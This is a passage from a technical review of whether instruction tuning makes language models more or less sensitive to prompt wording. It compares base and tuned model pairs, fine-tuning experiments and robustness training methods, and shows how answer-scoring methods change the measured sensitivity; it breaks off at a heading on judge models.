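LLaMA-7B's low accuracy also complicates the comparison. It got 31.1% of the MMLU questions right, and random guessing would give 25%. A model that answered just 8% of the questions reliably and guessed on the rest would score about the same as LLaMA-7B. The ten tuned models scored between 33.6% and 45.3%, and the more accurate ones tended to have smaller spreads (correlation −0.76). Instruction tuning may therefore have reduced the spread mainly by training the model to answer multiple-choice questions.

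A separate experiment by Chatterjee and colleagues supports this explanation. They added one solved MMLU question to the prompt, which shows a base model what kind of answer should follow. Llama 2's paraphrase score fell from 0.160 to 0.035 for the base model and from 0.135 to 0.064 for the chat model, so the base model became the less sensitive of the two. Much of its original sensitivity apparently came from a prompt that left the task unclear.

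Finally, the studies handled prompts differently. In the factual test, Fierro and colleagues gave tuned models requests in a chat format, such as "Please finish the sentence", and gave the base model, LLaMA, openings such as "Everyone knows that". They wanted a natural prompt for each model, because LLaMA would probably have done worse with instructions. But the different prompts may account for part of the difference between the models. The base model's score varied by 1.4 points between prompts, about half of the largest improvement the researchers found.

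Chatterjee and colleagues used the same plain question-and-answer templates for base and tuned models. This removes the difference in prompts but may put tuned models at a disadvantage, since they were trained to respond to a chat format. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tests whether models can track a character's false beliefs, addresses this problem by giving base and tuned models identical prompts, then retesting 21 tuned models with prompts in their own formats. Researchers studying wording sensitivity could do the same to check whether their conclusion holds with both kinds of prompts.

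### Opinions and values

Base models were usually more consistent than their tuned versions on opinion questions. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared base and tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi families on subjects ranging from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. They read the probabilities of the answer options directly, which avoids sampling noise. They measured inconsistency as the average distance of a model's answer distributions from a central distribution. This distance is zero when the distributions are identical and at most about 0.46 for questions with two options.

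When Moore and colleagues paraphrased the questions, every tuned model except Llama 3 70B was less consistent than its base model. Tuned Llama 3 70B's inconsistency was about a third lower than its base model's according to a figure caption, but higher according to a sentence in the paper. Poor paraphrases probably don't explain the general result, because the researchers checked all the English ones by hand and found that only three of the 657 on controversial subjects changed the meaning.

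The researchers also compared answers to different questions on the same topic. Average inconsistency was 0.12 for the Llama 3 70B base model and 0.19 for its tuned version. The tuned model's scores varied more by topic, from 0 to 0.45, compared with 0.07 to 0.20 for the base model. On women's rights, the tuned model was perfectly consistent, while the base model scored about 0.1. On euthanasia, the tuned model scored about 0.4 and the base model about 0.2.

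Sharpening would produce this pattern, since it shrinks shifts where a model has a clear preference and magnifies them where it is nearly undecided. Moore and colleagues did not match the models for sharpness, so the higher average for tuned models does not establish whether wording had a larger effect on their underlying preferences.

Giving different answers to two questions on the same topic is not always an error. Someone can consider euthanasia immoral and still want it to be legal. The 84 people who answered the same questions had an average inconsistency of 0.29, with scores for individual topics between 0 and 0.44. This pattern is closer to the tuned model's than to the base model's. A base model could also score well simply because its answers barely depend on the question.

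### Newer model families

Comparisons from 2026 include much newer models, but few isolate the effect of rewording. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested eight pairs of base and tuned models with up to a trillion parameters, from families including Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2. They conclude that tuned models are sensitive to prompt structure and lose accuracy sharply when problems are altered. For example, Kimi K2's tuned version solved 94.2% of the problems in a standard mathematics test and 76.3% in an altered version.

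These alterations changed the problems so that a memorised method of solution would no longer work, rather than paraphrasing them, and the new problems may be harder. Munjal and colleagues also report results on the altered problems only for tuned models, so we can't tell whether the base models would have lost less. The size of the loss is also uncertain. For the tuned Qwen3-14B, it was 38 points with one automatic grader and 16 with another.

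The closest they came to testing wording was adding "Let's think step by step" to questions about medical calculations. This raised the tuned Kimi K2's score from 38.0% to 70.1%. The base models' scores with and without the phrase are identical to two decimal places in every category, which suggests the researchers ran those models only once. Two of the base models, SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, also have the same scores as each other in six of seven categories, although different companies developed them, so at least one row is probably a copying error.

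The sampling method also favoured the base models. Munjal and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. Base models began each attempt with a different token, so their attempts varied. Tuned models ran at a temperature of 0.05, which turns a 60% preference between two options into one of more than 99.9%, so their 20 attempts were often nearly the same. The study is therefore better evidence about sampling methods than about wording.

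Tests with typos allow a more direct comparison. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) altered half the words in each MMLU question by mistyping, doubling or removing a character. The table, calculated from their results, shows how many points of accuracy each model lost.

| Pair | Mistyped: base | Mistyped: tuned | Doubled: base | Doubled: tuned | Removed: base | Removed: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
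| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 6.6 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 7.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Typos lowered the scores of the tuned versions less than those of the base models for Gemma 2 2B and Mistral, and more for Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1, whatever the type of typo. Most of these differences are small. When Kodavali and Singh repeated the procedure with other random typos, the scores varied with a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1 point, and only the difference for Gemma 7B was clearly larger than that. The results show no general effect of tuning on sensitivity to typos.

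Kodavali and Singh conclude that tuned models are more robust on open-ended tasks. They base this on edits that replaced one instruction with another, such as a ban on commas with a ban on semicolons. Handling both instructions well shows that a tuned model is good at following instructions, but the test does not show how it responds to two wordings of the same instruction.

Other recent work offers some evidence that tuning makes models more stable. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares pairs from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, using only statements that both models in a pair believe. This prevents a tuned model from looking more stable just because it believes more of the statements. The tuned model's beliefs were more stable in 28 of 36 comparisons, but the size of the effect varied widely and several comparisons showed the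 opposite. Belief stability also differs from insensitivity to wording. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a measure of the models' inner workings and found that tuned models were less sensitive to template changes, which agrees with most of the template results on MMLU.

### What a released pair cannot show

A tuned model has usually been through several kinds of training that its base model has not. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the developers of OLMo 3, an openly documented model family, first trained the 7-billion-parameter base model on about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by other models. To make the conversational version, they then used instruction tuning on another 2.2 million examples, direct preference optimisation on about 260,000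 pairs of better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning. If this version proved less sensitive to wording than its base model, any of these stages could be responsible.

Some developers also release intermediate versions, known as checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists checkpoints after each training stage for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, and an OLMo 3 model that had reinforcement learning without instruction tuning. Measuring wording sensitivity at each checkpoint would show at which stage it changed. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses this approach for a different ability, recalling information from the prompt. OLMo 2 7B failed 194 times out of 400 as a base model, 58 times after instruction tuning, and 49 and 48 times after the two later stages.

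Even if sensitivity to wording clearly dropped at one stage, the cause would be uncertain, because each stage introduces both new data and a new training method. A checkpoint labelled as instruction-tuned may also have had extensive reasoning training first, as the OLMo 3 conversational model did.

For many other models, researchers cannot examine the tuning data. Moore and colleagues cite this as one reason they could not explain the lower consistency of their tuned models. Without the data, researchers also cannot check whether the test wordings resemble those in training.

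## Experiments that fine-tune a model and measure it before and after

Researchers who train a model themselves know what changed between two measurements. They start from fixed weights, choose the training data and method, and run the same sensitivity test before and after training. Unlike researchers who compare released pairs of models, they can also repeat the training with one change, such as a reworded training instruction, and see whether the result differs.

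Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning shows the effect of the whole training run, including anything the model learned about the format of the task. To measure the effect of one ingredient, researchers need to compare two runs that differ only in that ingredient. They should also repeat each run with different seeds, the numbers that fix random choices such as the order of the training examples, because these choices lead to slightly different models.

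The drawback is cost. None of the models that researchers trained in the experiments below has more than 9 billion parameters.

### Instruction tuning from a base model

The released pairs that Chatterjee and colleagues tested mixed instruction tuning with training on human preferences. To separate the two, they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on FLAN alone, the instruction dataset from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. The table gives the POSIX scores before and after.

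| Task and change | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, typos | 0.083 → 0.113 | 0.065 → 0.140 |
| MMLU, templates | 1.120 → 0.229 | 1.222 → 0.668 |
| MMLU, paraphrases | 0.160 → 0.163 | 0.108 → 0.187 |
| Open-ended, typos | 0.146 → 0.317 | 0.180 → 0.284 |
| Open-ended, templates | 0.202 → 0.166 | 0.217 → 0.163 |
| Open-ended, paraphrases | 0.252 → 0.267 | 0.242 → 0.278 |

Sensitivity to templates fell in all four comparisons, including by 80% for Llama 2 on MMLU. Sensitivity to typos rose in all four, by 36% to 117%. Sensitivity to paraphrases barely changed in Llama 2 and rose in Mistral.

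Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that the large drop on MMLU comes from FLAN, which has many multiple-choice questions in a variety of templates. The other rows fit this explanation, because FLAN's templates vary the text around a question but not the question itself, while the typos and paraphrases in this test changed the question. If this explanation is right, the models became steadier only under the kind of variation they had trained on.

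In the released pairs, Llama 2's chat version was far more sensitive than its base model to paraphrases of open-ended requests, with a score of 0.660. The FLAN version in this experiment was not, so either different instruction data or RLHF must account for most of the chat model's increase.

With two models and one training run each, the experiment cannot show how much the scores would vary from run to run.

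### Changing what the training rewards

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* covers more models and varies an ingredient that most studies leave fixed. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. In conventional instruction tuning, it is the average negative log-probability of the response tokens. The model reads the prompt, but the loss gives it no credit for predicting the prompt's tokens. The study gives each part its own weight:

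L = −[λₚ × Σ log P(prompt tokens) + λᵣ × Σ log P(response tokens)] / N

Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, and N is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. Setting λₚ to 0 and λᵣ to 1 gives conventional instruction tuning. Setting both to 1 treats the prompt and response as ordinary text, as in base model training.

The researchers tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which gives 35 usable combinations. They used each combination to tune five base models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on three instruction datasets (about 1,000, 52,000 and 150,000 examples). This produced 525 tuned models. They then measured POSIX on reworded versions of 5,000 open-ended requests.

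Conventional tuning gave the least sensitive model for one of the 15 pairs of base model and dataset. This count alone is no evidence against the conventional loss, because a combination of weights picked at random from 35 would come first for fewer than one of the 15 pairs on average.

Conventional tuning often left a model more sensitive to wording than its base model, and for Llama 3 8B this happened with all three datasets. Lowering the weight on the response consistently reduced sensitivity.

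One explanation in the study is that giving responses full weight makes a model overfit to common response patterns. Conventional tuning also lowered the probability that models assigned to prompts, while the probability of responses stayed about the same in most models. The study suggests that getting worse at predicting prompts may harm a model's understanding of instructions, but it does not test this separately.

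Some of the lower sensitivity at low response weights may come from doing less instruction tuning. A model trained with a low response weight learns less about how to respond, and with a weight of zero it trains on the requests alone. In 55 of 75 tests of ability, the best response weight was at least 0.4, so the researchers recommend a moderate weight as a compromise.

The test has two limitations. The 5,000 requests came from one of the three training datasets, so a third of the models had trained on the original versions of those requests. The study also did not match the models for sharpness, and sharpening alone can raise POSIX. The FLAN experiment has the same weakness, and the same four researchers ran both experiments.

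### Adding training on a single task

Choi tested only models that had already been instruction-tuned, so the results show what further training on one task does to a tuned model, but not what instruction tuning does to a base model. However, the design is unusually careful, with ten test wordings, three seeds and confidence intervals.

The task was to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Each model trained on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages, half of them relevant, and always saw the same instruction. Choi used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The test used ten other instructions, which GPT-5.5 drafted and Choi checked by hand. For each test query, the model ranked 100 passages by the score

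s = log P(Relevant) − log P(Irrelevant)

Ranking quality was measured by nDCG@10, which is highest when the most relevant passages fill the first ten places in order of relevance. It ranges from 0 to 1, and the figures below are multiplied by 100. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of nDCG@10 across the ten instructions.

The score s is a difference in log-probabilities, so sharpening that multiplies every score by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged and can't explain a fall in sensitivity. But the ranking also stays the same if an instruction raises every passage's score equally, so this design would miss a wording that made the model more likely to call everything relevant.

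The table shows sensitivity before training and after training with either a short or a detailed instruction. The short instruction is only to judge whether the passage answers the query, while the detailed one defines relevance strictly. The last column is the detailed result minus the short one, with its 95% interval.

| Model | Before | After, short | After, detailed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
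| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.05 | 2.65 | 2.99 | 0.34 (−0.43 to 1.15) |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.32 | 1.43 | 1.52 | 0.09 (−0.30 to 0.69) |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.26 | 0.86 | 1.89 | 1.03 (0.21 to 1.73) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.24 (−0.13 to 0.86) |
| Mistral 7B | 1.74 | 1.65 | 1.55 | −0.09 (−0.44 to 0.27) |

For the two smaller Qwen3 models, training reduced sensitivity by 54% to 71%, and all four intervals exclude zero. Most of the reduction came from the wordings that had worked worst. Before training, the 1.7B model scored 20.0 with "Does the passage answer the query?" and 47.5 with its best instruction. After training with the short instruction, it scored 48.0 and 54.2 with those two wordings.

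Better ranking may explain some of the drop in sensitivity after training, but not all of it. The 4B model trained with the detailed instruction and the untrained 8B model both averaged 71.0 and had similar sensitivities (1.52 and 1.26), which suggests that the trained model was less sensitive because it ranked better. But the 1.7B model trained with the short instruction was less sensitive than the untrained 4B model (2.65 against 3.32), even though its average was 11 points lower.

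At 8B, sensitivity fell by 0.39 with the short instruction (interval −1.51 to 0.32) and rose by 0.63 with the detailed one (−0.73 to 1.66). Neither change is distinguishable from zero, but the difference between them is, because both are measured from the same starting value and any error in that value cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. For all three seeds, the change was more positive with the detailed instruction than with the short one.

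One test instruction accounts for the increase in standard deviation after training with the detailed instruction. With "Does the passage answer the query?", the 8B model's score fell from 70.2 to 69.0 after training, while most other wordings improved. Without that test instruction, the standard deviation of the average scores is about 1.3 both before and after training, and the gap between the two training instructions shrinks from about 1.0 to 0.6.

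The short training instruction may simply have been closer to the test wordings. It contains the phrase "decide whether the passage answers the query", which appears verbatim in at least one test instruction. Choi points out that the training instructions differ in both length and explicitness, so the experiment cannot show which property matters.

At 8B, a third training instruction, intermediate in detail, gave almost the same result as the detailed one, 1.06 higher than with the short instruction (0.25 to 1.73). This is weaker confirmation than it seems because both comparisons use the same three models trained with the short instruction. If those models happened to be unusually stable, both differences would be too large.

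Results from the other model families are inconclusive. Gemma showed a difference in the same direction for all three seeds, but the interval includes zero. Mistral showed no such difference and hardly changed, although it was initially more sensitive than Qwen3 8B and had more room to improve. These results all come from one scoring method, and on a second task Choi found that the apparent effect of training depended on the method used.

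### Familiar and unfamiliar wordings

Sun and colleagues compared instructions from the models' training data with 319 new ones on MMLU and selected tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Graduate students in language technology who had used instruction-tuned models wrote the new instructions.

The average losses with the new instructions were 2.2 to 5.6 points, but losses varied widely between tasks. T0++, a model with 11 billion parameters, lost 11.4 points on yes/no tasks but nothing on MMLU. Two versions of Alpaca, a tuned LLaMA model, lost 14 and 16 points when sorting texts into several categories.

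The paper also reports how much accuracy varied between instructions, which is a closer measure of wording sensitivity. Averaged over the task types, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.7 to 2.3 points for familiar instructions and 2.8 to 5.2 for new ones. (The paper prints an average of 14.0 for one model, but the four figures being averaged give 4.9.) Flan-T5 3B was the most extreme case, with accuracy varying three times as much across new instructions as across familiar ones. Testing it only with instructions from the training data would have made it look much more robust than it was.

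Sun and colleagues tested versions of Flan-T5 from 80 million to 11 billion parameters and found that the gap in performance between familiar and new instructions did not shrink in larger models.

The two sets of instructions may differ in more than familiarity. The familiar ones were general, suitable for any multiple-choice question or any classification task, while students wrote most of the new ones for a particular task. The students' instructions may also have been more varied or harder to follow. The experiment did not include a base model as a control, which would have had no instruction tuning on either set. If a base model's accuracy also varied more across the students' instructions, familiarity would not be the reason.

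Some evidence suggests that models handle new instructions better when they resemble familiar ones. Sun and colleagues used the internal representations of the largest Flan-T5 model to measure how far each new instruction was from the nearest familiar one. The new MMLU instructions were the closest, and performance fell by only 0.5 points on them, compared with 2.0 to 3.4 points on the three types of BIG-bench task. Across individual instructions, however, distance was only weakly related to the drop in performance (p = 0.08).

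### Training a model to treat paraphrases alike

Sun and colleagues also tried to close the gap, by teaching a tuned model to give the same answer to an instruction and its paraphrase:

1. GPT-4 paraphrases about 1,000 instructions from the training data.
2. The researchers freeze the model and add a few trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of every input.
3. They train these vectors to predict the correct response and to bring the model's output distribution under the paraphrase close to its distribution under the original. The penalty for a mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

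With the students' instructions, Flan-T5 3B's accuracy rose by 0.4 points on MMLU and 1.8 on BIG-bench, and Alpaca 7B's rose by 2.1 and 3.7. On BIG-bench, the gap between familiar and new instructions fell from 4.2 to 2.2 points for Flan-T5 and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca. Retraining all of the model's weights on the same paraphrases, without the soft prompt, lowered accuracy by up to nine points.

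This was a fair test of new wordings, because GPT-4 wrote the training paraphrases and people wrote the test instructions. It did not cover other changes, such as typos. The results are averages, so they show that new instructions worked better but not whether accuracy varied less between instructions.

### Four training methods compared

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, compared several robustness methods under the same conditions. The experiments start from four base models and use 48 training datasets. Each dataset comes with several hand-written wordings, which vary both phrasing and layout. The simplest form of training uses one wording per dataset, and the other methods use several:

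- Mixing puts every example into the training data in several wordings and shuffles them all together.
- PPCL, a consistency method, processes all the wordings of an example at once. It adds a penalty when the model's answer distributions differ between wordings.
- CoIN, a contrastive method, works on the model's internal representations. It pulls together two wordings of the same example and pushes them away from other examples that have different answers.
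- Prompt-TIES, which Sadrieh developed, works on the gradients, the changes that each wording calls for in the model's parameters. It sets the smallest 20% of these changes to zero. For each parameter, it then finds the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes that point that way.

Sadrieh measured sensitivity by calculating how much a model's score on each question varied across wordings. The calculation left out questions that the model could not answer under any wording, so that consistent failure would not count as stability. The score was Rouge-L, which measures the overlap between the model's text and the correct answer.

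To see how much of this variation a dataset average hides, Sadrieh compared the gap between the best and worst wording for each question with the same gap for the whole dataset. The dataset gap was on average 54% smaller than the per-question gap, because different questions had different best wordings.

The next table shows the percentage by which each method changed the variance, relative to the average of three models trained on one wording per dataset. The first figure in each cell is for new questions from the training datasets, in wordings used for training. The second is for 11 datasets whose task types and wordings did not appear in training.

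| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | −62 / −11 | −76 / −14 | −53 / −9 | −32 / +3 |
| PPCL | −59 / −3 | −77 / −38 | −37 / +5 | −40 / +9 |
| CoIN | −29 / −8 | −46 / −5 | −26 / −4 | −68 / −8 |
| Prompt-TIES | −79 / −48 | −77 / −28 | −77 / −59 | −29 / +6 |

Training on a mix of wordings made the models much more consistent across those wordings, but the benefit nearly vanished on new tasks with new wordings. One would expect this if the training mostly made the models familiar with those particular wordings. Because the tasks and wordings changed together, the experiment cannot show how much each change reduced the benefit.

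Training on more wordings reduced the variance only modestly. For Llama 3.2 1B on the new tasks, it fell from 0.149 with one wording per dataset to 0.127 with two, 0.120 with three and 0.114 with about five. But a model trained only on the third wording had a variance of 0.103, lower than any of the mixtures. The models with several wordings also trained for several times as many steps, so extra training could account for part of the drop in variance, although Sadrieh saw no gain from longer training in early trials.

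PPCL and CoIN can each meet their training objective without making a model more robust. In the Llama models, PPCL brought the answer distributions closer together on the training tasks, but the improvement did not carry over to new tasks. CoIN met its objective only at the end of the answer, where the training was applied. It compares wordings of one example, which share an answer, with other examples, which have different answers, so a model can meet the objective by representing the answer and ignoring the question. When Sadrieh applied CoIN at the end of the prompt instead, the representations there separated by meaning, but sensitivity did not improve and Qwen3 0.6B's score fell by 4.4 points.

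Prompt-TIES has the best results on new tasks, but only for the two small models. Sadrieh trained the 8B models with LoRA instead of training all the weights, so either the size or the training method could explain the difference. Prompt-TIES is based on the idea that wordings interfere with one another during training. In Llama 3.2 1B, the changes for at least two wordings had opposite signs in 57% of the parameters. However, five unrelated sets of changes would conflict in 94% of them, so the wordings agreed more than the 57% figure suggests.

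Two other results in the thesis cast doubt on the size of the improvement. Prompt-TIES cut the variance by 44% for Llama 3.2 1B and 50% for Qwen3 0.6B relative to the fairest baseline, a model trained on the same batches with gradients averaged as usual. But the divergence between wordings in the probabilities for the first answer token changed little, from 0.081 to 0.083 for Llama and from 0.080 to 0.075 for Qwen. And when Sadrieh had the models choose from a list of possible answers instead of writing one, the variance fell by only 11% for Llama and 2% for Qwen. The method may have changed how consistently the small models write their answers more than how consistently they choose them.

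The thesis compares tuned models only with one another, so it shows which kind of tuning gives steadier results but not whether the base models were less steady. It also leaves out typos, which Sadrieh names as a limitation. This omission matters because in the FLAN experiment, which used many templates, tuning made two models less sensitive to template changes but more sensitive to typos.

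## How the scoring of answers changes the measured sensitivity

Sadrieh's results suggest that how much training appears to reduce a model's sensitivity to wording can depend on how answers are scored. To score an answer, researchers take the listed answer with the highest probability (forced choice), match the written text against a pattern, or ask a second language model (a judge model) whether the reply is correct.

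### One correct answer scored three ways

A tuned model might be asked "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" with the options A. snow, B. wind, C. hail and D. rain. If it replies, "That would be wind, because the others fall from clouds," the answer is correct but doesn't begin with a letter.

Forced choice usually compares the probabilities of the four answer letters as the first token of the reply and ignores the sentence the model would write. Suppose the correct answer is B, "wind", and the model would give it in a sentence starting with "That". If "That" has a probability of 99.9%, A 0.04%, B 0.03% and the other letters less, the scoring program picks A and marks the model wrong. If another wording ends with "Reply with one letter", the model might give B a probability of 99%. Forced choice then records a change of answer, although the model would have written "wind"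 or B both times.

A text-matching program extracts the answer from the text of the model's reply. If it searches for "Answer:" followed by a letter, it marks correct replies wrong when they don't use that format. Looser rules cause different mistakes. For example, a program that takes the first standalone capital letter would record the answer in "A gust of wind isn't precipitation, so B" as A.

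A judge model receives the question, the correct answer and the reply. It should easily match "That would be wind" to "B. wind", so only the judge scores this reply correctly.

### First tokens that disagree with written answers

In some tuned models, the most likely first letter often differs from the written answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in six tuned models. On MMLU, when the models were told to give only a single letter, the two differed on 51% of questions for the 7B chat version of Llama 2, 13% for the 70B version and 9% to 15% for three models from Mistral. On opinion questions, the rate for the 7B Llama 2 model reached 66%, because many replies opened with a phrase such as "Sure" or refused to answer.

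A template can also affect the first token more than the written answer. One template contained a sample question ending in "Answer: C". With that template, the 70B chat model's most likely letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the instruction asked it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly among the options.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, measured sensitivity on MMLU using both first-token and written answers. They altered each question several times and calculated the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the answer never changes. The table shows the entropy for first-token answers, then for written ones.

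| Tuned model | First token and text disagree | Typos | Option order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 0.32, 0.34 | 0.52, 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35% | 0.53, 0.33 | 0.96, 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51% | 0.63, 0.40 | 1.04, 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 57% | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.87, 0.56 |

For the three models with frequent disagreements, the first-token figures were 50% to 60% higher. For Mistral, the scoring method made almost no difference.

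In a 2023 survey experiment by Tjuatja and colleagues, typos shifted the answers of Llama 2 chat models more than those of their base models. The experiment sampled single letters as answers, and some typos may have changed the letter without changing the answer the model would have written. This would make tuning look worse than it was.

Refusals can also make written answers look too stable. Llama 2's 7B chat version refused about half of the opinion questions.

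In newer tuned models, the first token may be only weakly related to the answer that follows. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the tuned Gemma 4 31B gave one first token a probability of 99.5% on mathematics problems, but making it start with a less likely token hardly changed its accuracy. The base model's accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the twentieth most likely. A measure based on first tokens could therefore show a large effect of wording in a tuned model even when its final answers stay the same.

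*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that forced choice can fail badly without any visible error. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, allowing only five numbers as answers. Qwen3 4B usually began by answering the quoted question instead. In one example, it gave the letter A nearly all the probability and the five numbers a combined total of about five trillionths. Forced choice still produced a forecast, because it rescales the probabilities of the permitted answers to sum to one.

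On average, forecasts from three Qwen3 models were no better than chance at separating the questions a reader got right from those the reader got wrong (0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The figure rose to 0.62 when the researchers started the models' replies for them with "Out of 100 such readers, about".

Guo and colleagues recommend checking the option mass, the total probability of the permitted answers' first tokens before rescaling. In a wording experiment, the option mass should be high under every wording. Otherwise the researcher may be comparing a clear preference under one wording with the relative probabilities of answers the model was unlikely to give under another. Scores can still be useful when the option mass is low. In another of their tests, comparing "True" with "False" predicted whether an answer was correct, although the models were extremely unlikely to write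 either word.

Whether forced choice or written answers give higher scores can depend on the model. On a cybersecurity test in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by log-probability and 45.7% on its written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. The two methods therefore ranked the models in opposite orders.

### Twelve templates and a judge model

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from scoring. They tested seven tuned models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each. The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the form of the reply, from "Response:" to "I have chosen option [choice]". For these questions, the researchers compared log-likelihood scoring, a form of forced choice, with scoring by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

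The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, or 28 points. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so under the worst template the scores showed no sign that the model knew any science. Under the judge model, its average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.005, or half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with that standard deviation over twelve templates. It may be a misprint for 1.7.)

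The ranking of models also became more consistent across templates. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the rank correlation between templates rose from about 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means two templates give the same order and 0 is the average for unrelated orders.

Scoring methods other than a judge model can also remedy the problem. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a program that checks whether two expressions are equal gave the same rank correlation as the judge, 0.96. Scoring by word overlap works less well. On questions about stories, it gives the reply "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

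Rankings were less stable on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring with the judge raised the rank correlation for the four open models from 0.15 to only 0.50. Including three commercial models raised it to 0.90, probably because their scores are further from those of the open models.

Hua and colleagues also retested older tuned models. For Llama 2's 7B chat version, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points under rule-based scoring to 1.8 under the judge, while average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%. Earlier studies that used log-likelihood scoring may therefore have overstated how sensitive tuned models are to templates. Hua and colleagues tested no base models, so their results do not show whether better scoring would widen or narrow the difference that tuning makes. They also left the questions unchanged, so the results provide little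 evidence about paraphrases.

### Stable averages and changing answers

To check the judge, three students marked Gemma-2's replies to 50 questions under all twelve templates on each multiple-choice benchmark, and GPT-4.1-mini's replies on the other three benchmarks. The judge mostly agreed with the students. By their marking, Gemma-2 was either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve on 86% of ARC-Challenge questions, but on only 52% of GPQA questions. On the other 24 of the 50 GPQA questions, the template affected whether the model was right, and automatic scoring cannot be the cause.

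Hua and colleagues present these figures as further evidence of stability. They are also evidence of how much a stable average can hide. The ARC-Challenge test set has 1,172 questions. If correctness changes with the template on 14% of them, that is about 164 questions. Suppose the model gets each of these right under a random half of the templates. On average, 82 are right under any one template, and the standard deviation of that number is

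√(164 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 6.4 questions

Dividing by 1,172 gives 0.5 points of accuracy, almost exactly what Hua and colleagues observed. We would therefore expect the average under the judge to be this steady even if whether an answer was correct depended on the template for about one question in seven.

The GPQA figure would be higher than 52% with only two templates. The agreement statistic that Hua and colleagues report implies that switching between two randomly chosen templates changed whether the answer was correct on at most 16% of GPQA questions. This excludes changes from one wrong answer to another.

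### A test where nearly every reply was valid

Forced choice and written answers can lead to different conclusions even when a model follows the required format. Choi used only forced choice in the passage-ranking experiments but compared the two methods on product search. Qwen3 8B, which was already tuned, judged whether products were relevant to a query, before and after further training on this task with either the first or the tenth of ten instructions. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across all ten instructions, in percentage points.

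| Scoring | Before | After, first instruction | After, tenth instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Forced choice | 1.36 | 1.19 | 1.38 |

Training appeared to make the model more sensitive to wording when it was scored by free generation, but not when it was scored by forced choice. Average accuracy was almost the same under both methods, and 99.8% of the generated replies began with a valid label, so invalid replies cannot explain the difference.

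Near-ties may explain part of why the scoring method changes the measured sensitivity. At temperature zero, free generation picks the most likely first token, while forced choice compares the probabilities of whole labels. Suppose "Relevant" is one token with a probability of 49%, and "Irrelevant" is two tokens, the first with a probability of 50% and the second following it 97% of the time. Free generation produces "Irrelevant" because its first token is more likely. Forced choice picks "Relevant" because the whole label "Irrelevant" has a probability of 48.5%.

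The evidence for a disagreement is weak. Choi gives no confidence intervals for this test. The accuracies before training are all multiples of 1/600, which suggests a test of 600 query–product pairs. If so, the 0.33-point gap between the methods after training with the tenth instruction would be a difference of two pairs.

The two training instructions were also among the ten test instructions, and each trained model did best with the one it had trained on. Over the eight instructions that neither model trained on, the standard deviation of accuracy in free generation went from 1.3 points to 0.7 after training with the first instruction and to 1.4 after training with the tenth. Under forced choice, it went from 1.4 points to 0.6 and 1.0, respectively. These figures use accuracies averaged over three training runs, which makes the standard deviations after training somewhat too low. Most of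 the apparent increase in sensitivity therefore came from each model's higher accuracy with the instruction it had trained on.

### Judge models are sensitive to wording too

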